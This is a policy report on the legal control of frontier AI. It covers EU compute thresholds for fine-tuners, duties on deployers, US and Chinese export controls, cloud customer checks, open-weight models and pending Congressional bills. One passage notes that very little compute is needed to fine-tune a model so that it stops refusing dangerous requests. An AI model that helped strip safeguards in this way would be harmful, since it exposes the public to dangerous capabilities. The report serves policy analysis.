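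According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a more permanent version, in which all frontier developers would have to join a self-regulatory organisation. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The Cato Institute cites FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry. Critics fear that the members would control such a body, which is more plausible with five members than with thousands.

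### Fine-tuners and the one-third rule

The EU has the clearest rule on when a fine-tuner becomes responsible for a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a general-purpose model become providers, with a developer's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that these duties cover only the modification. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose further training always counts as part of the same model.

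A modifier often can't find out how much compute the original took. In that case, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, the line for a model with systemic risk is one third of the 10²⁵ threshold:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The $7 fine-tuning run described earlier took 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Reaching the threshold would take about 800,000 times as much compute and cost about $5.3 million. The $2,000 reinforcement learning run was below the threshold by a factor of about 9,000.

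The rule matters only to companies whose modifications come close to a new training run. Anysphere, which built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, might be one. The trillion tokens of continued pre-training assumed earlier would use about 6 per cent of the fallback amount, but that excludes Anysphere's large-scale reinforcement learning. The threshold is also lower for a smaller original model. One third of the compute behind Olmo 3 32B would cost a modifier roughly $590,000.

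The two state laws do not cover ordinary fine-tuners, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP of its own computing power.

The one-third compute threshold makes sense for the hospital that adapts a model to write up notes. It makes less sense for someone who trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, because that takes very little compute. The Commission calls one third an "indicative" criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In principle, it could therefore act against a small modification with a large effect, though it would still have to find the person who made it.

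Intermediaries are easier to find than individual builders. Hugging Face can take down an uploaded model, and a hosted fine-tuning service such as Tinker can refuse a customer. Neither can stop a person who trains a model on a rented chip and keeps it private.

### Agent builders

The online shop in the earlier example changed no weights, so it is not normally responsible for the model. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer keeps the duties that EU rules attach to the model, and the business that builds the model into a product takes on the duties that attach to AI systems. If the developer has explicitly kept its model out of the European market, a business that brings it in can inherit the developer's duties as well.

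A business's legal duties depend mostly on what its agent does. The shop's customers have to know they are dealing with a machine, and ordinary consumer and privacy law still applies. The AI Act treats using an agent to rank job applicants' CVs as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer who does this will have to follow the supplier's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep records of what the system did.

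The American state laws have no equivalent. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers (those who put a model to use) "as a separate class". A customer harmed by an agent has to rely on general law, such as negligence law.

Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that China's Supreme People's Court has chosen a fault-based approach for software, under which harm alone doesn't make a provider liable. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous the software, the greater the duty of care developers and providers have relative to users. If other courts agree, then as agents do more by themselves, responsibility will move back towards companies that claimants can easily find.

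Nobody can inspect millions of agents in advance, so most of these duties have an effect only after something goes wrong, or because a business fears that it will. They work on a hospital that could lose its licence, but not on a criminal gang that combines a ready-made scaffold with an open-weight model.

### Chips, cloud customers and accounts

Governments can also control access to the chips builders need. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The first rules applied only to chips that had both a high computing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links and which DeepSeek used to train V3. The United States tightened the rules to cover the H800 in October 2023.

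AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but says Chinese developers are finding workarounds. One workaround may be smuggling. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe angry congressional hearings in December about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he had not known about it.

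Another workaround is to rent chips in a third country, which a cloud company can prevent only if it knows who its customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. These checks suit routes 1 and 2. A customer who wants 33,000 linked chips for 100 days is conspicuous, though a front company could still hide who is paying. A fine-tuning job that uses one chip for an afternoon is hard to distinguish from other small jobs.

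Developers of closed models check their customers too, but Anthropic says the Chinese companies it accused of distillation got past its checks.

In June 2026 the American government tried to restrict access to AI models as a form of export control. *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both on June 12. The stated worry was that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026). Egan, a former government lawyer, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A customer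 account usually shows a payment card and a country, not a nationality, so a company can hardly obey such an order without cutting off many people it was allowed to serve.

### China's draft and its open-source exemption

China proposed export controls of its own on October 16. The announcement by 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, covers 23 AI technologies. According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗, the draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of these conditions:

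- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least two trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank in the world's top ten

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the draft's parameter limit, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro qualifies because of its ranking. But the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. This exemption applies to V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, but not to ERNIE 5.0, which is a closed model.

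The rules are also lenient toward new open releases. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson says that companies open-sourcing restricted AI technology will get an automatic licence, more or less on filing. The controls apply when a company transfers ownership of restricted technology, licenses it for use abroad, comes under foreign control or installs a restricted model on servers overseas, but not when foreigners use a Chinese model through an API or an app.

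Until the final list takes effect, exporters only have to register. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The draft is therefore hardest on a Chinese company that wants to sell an unpublished model to a foreign customer, and easiest on one that releases the weights publicly. This could change, since officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a July report cited by AsiaOne.

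### What a downloaded model escapes

Once a developer has published a model's weights, most of these controls stop applying to the copies.

| Control | Effect before release | Effect on a copy someone has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| EU and state duties on developers | The developer has to assess the model and report on it | The developer can still face penalties, but nobody can withdraw the copy |
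| One-third rule | None | Applies only to very large modifications |
| Duties on businesses that deploy AI | None | Apply in full to a business that regulators can identify |
| Developers' customer checks | None, unless the developer also sells access | None |
| American chip controls | Make training harder for Chinese developers | Matter only to someone who needs many restricted chips |
| Checks by cloud companies | Can reveal a large training run | Little, if the user rents a few chips or owns them |
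| China's draft controls | An automatic licence | None, because the technology is already public |

Regulators can still reach a company such as Airbnb after it downloads Qwen, because the law can regulate what the company does with the model. The model's developer is harder to reach. New York's RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, so a Chinese model running on a server there could fall under it. But a developer with no office or sales in New York has little reason to fear a fine.

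The best opportunity to control an open-weight model therefore comes before its release, in the country where its developer works. At the end of 2026, the developers of the strongest open models work in China.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Hashim and colleagues consider three of them serious proposals on frontier AI. None had passed by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

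| Bill | Main sponsors | What a developer would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Checks by independent organisations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Checks by independent organisations, and government approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the company, binding safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

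The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, had Republican backing and aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its lead Republican, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on to the new version. Only the SAFE AI Act now has a sponsor from each party.

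All three bills focus on developers of advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would regulate their work most extensively, because it would require testing before a company used a model internally as well as before release. It would also let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its liability rule could also affect agent builders, since a developer might have to pay when a customer's agent harmed a third party in a way nobody intended.

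Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed, although emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once. Even if Congress passed it immediately, the testing regime would not begin until mid-2028. If open-weight models then trailed closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, they would match closed models released before the tests began.
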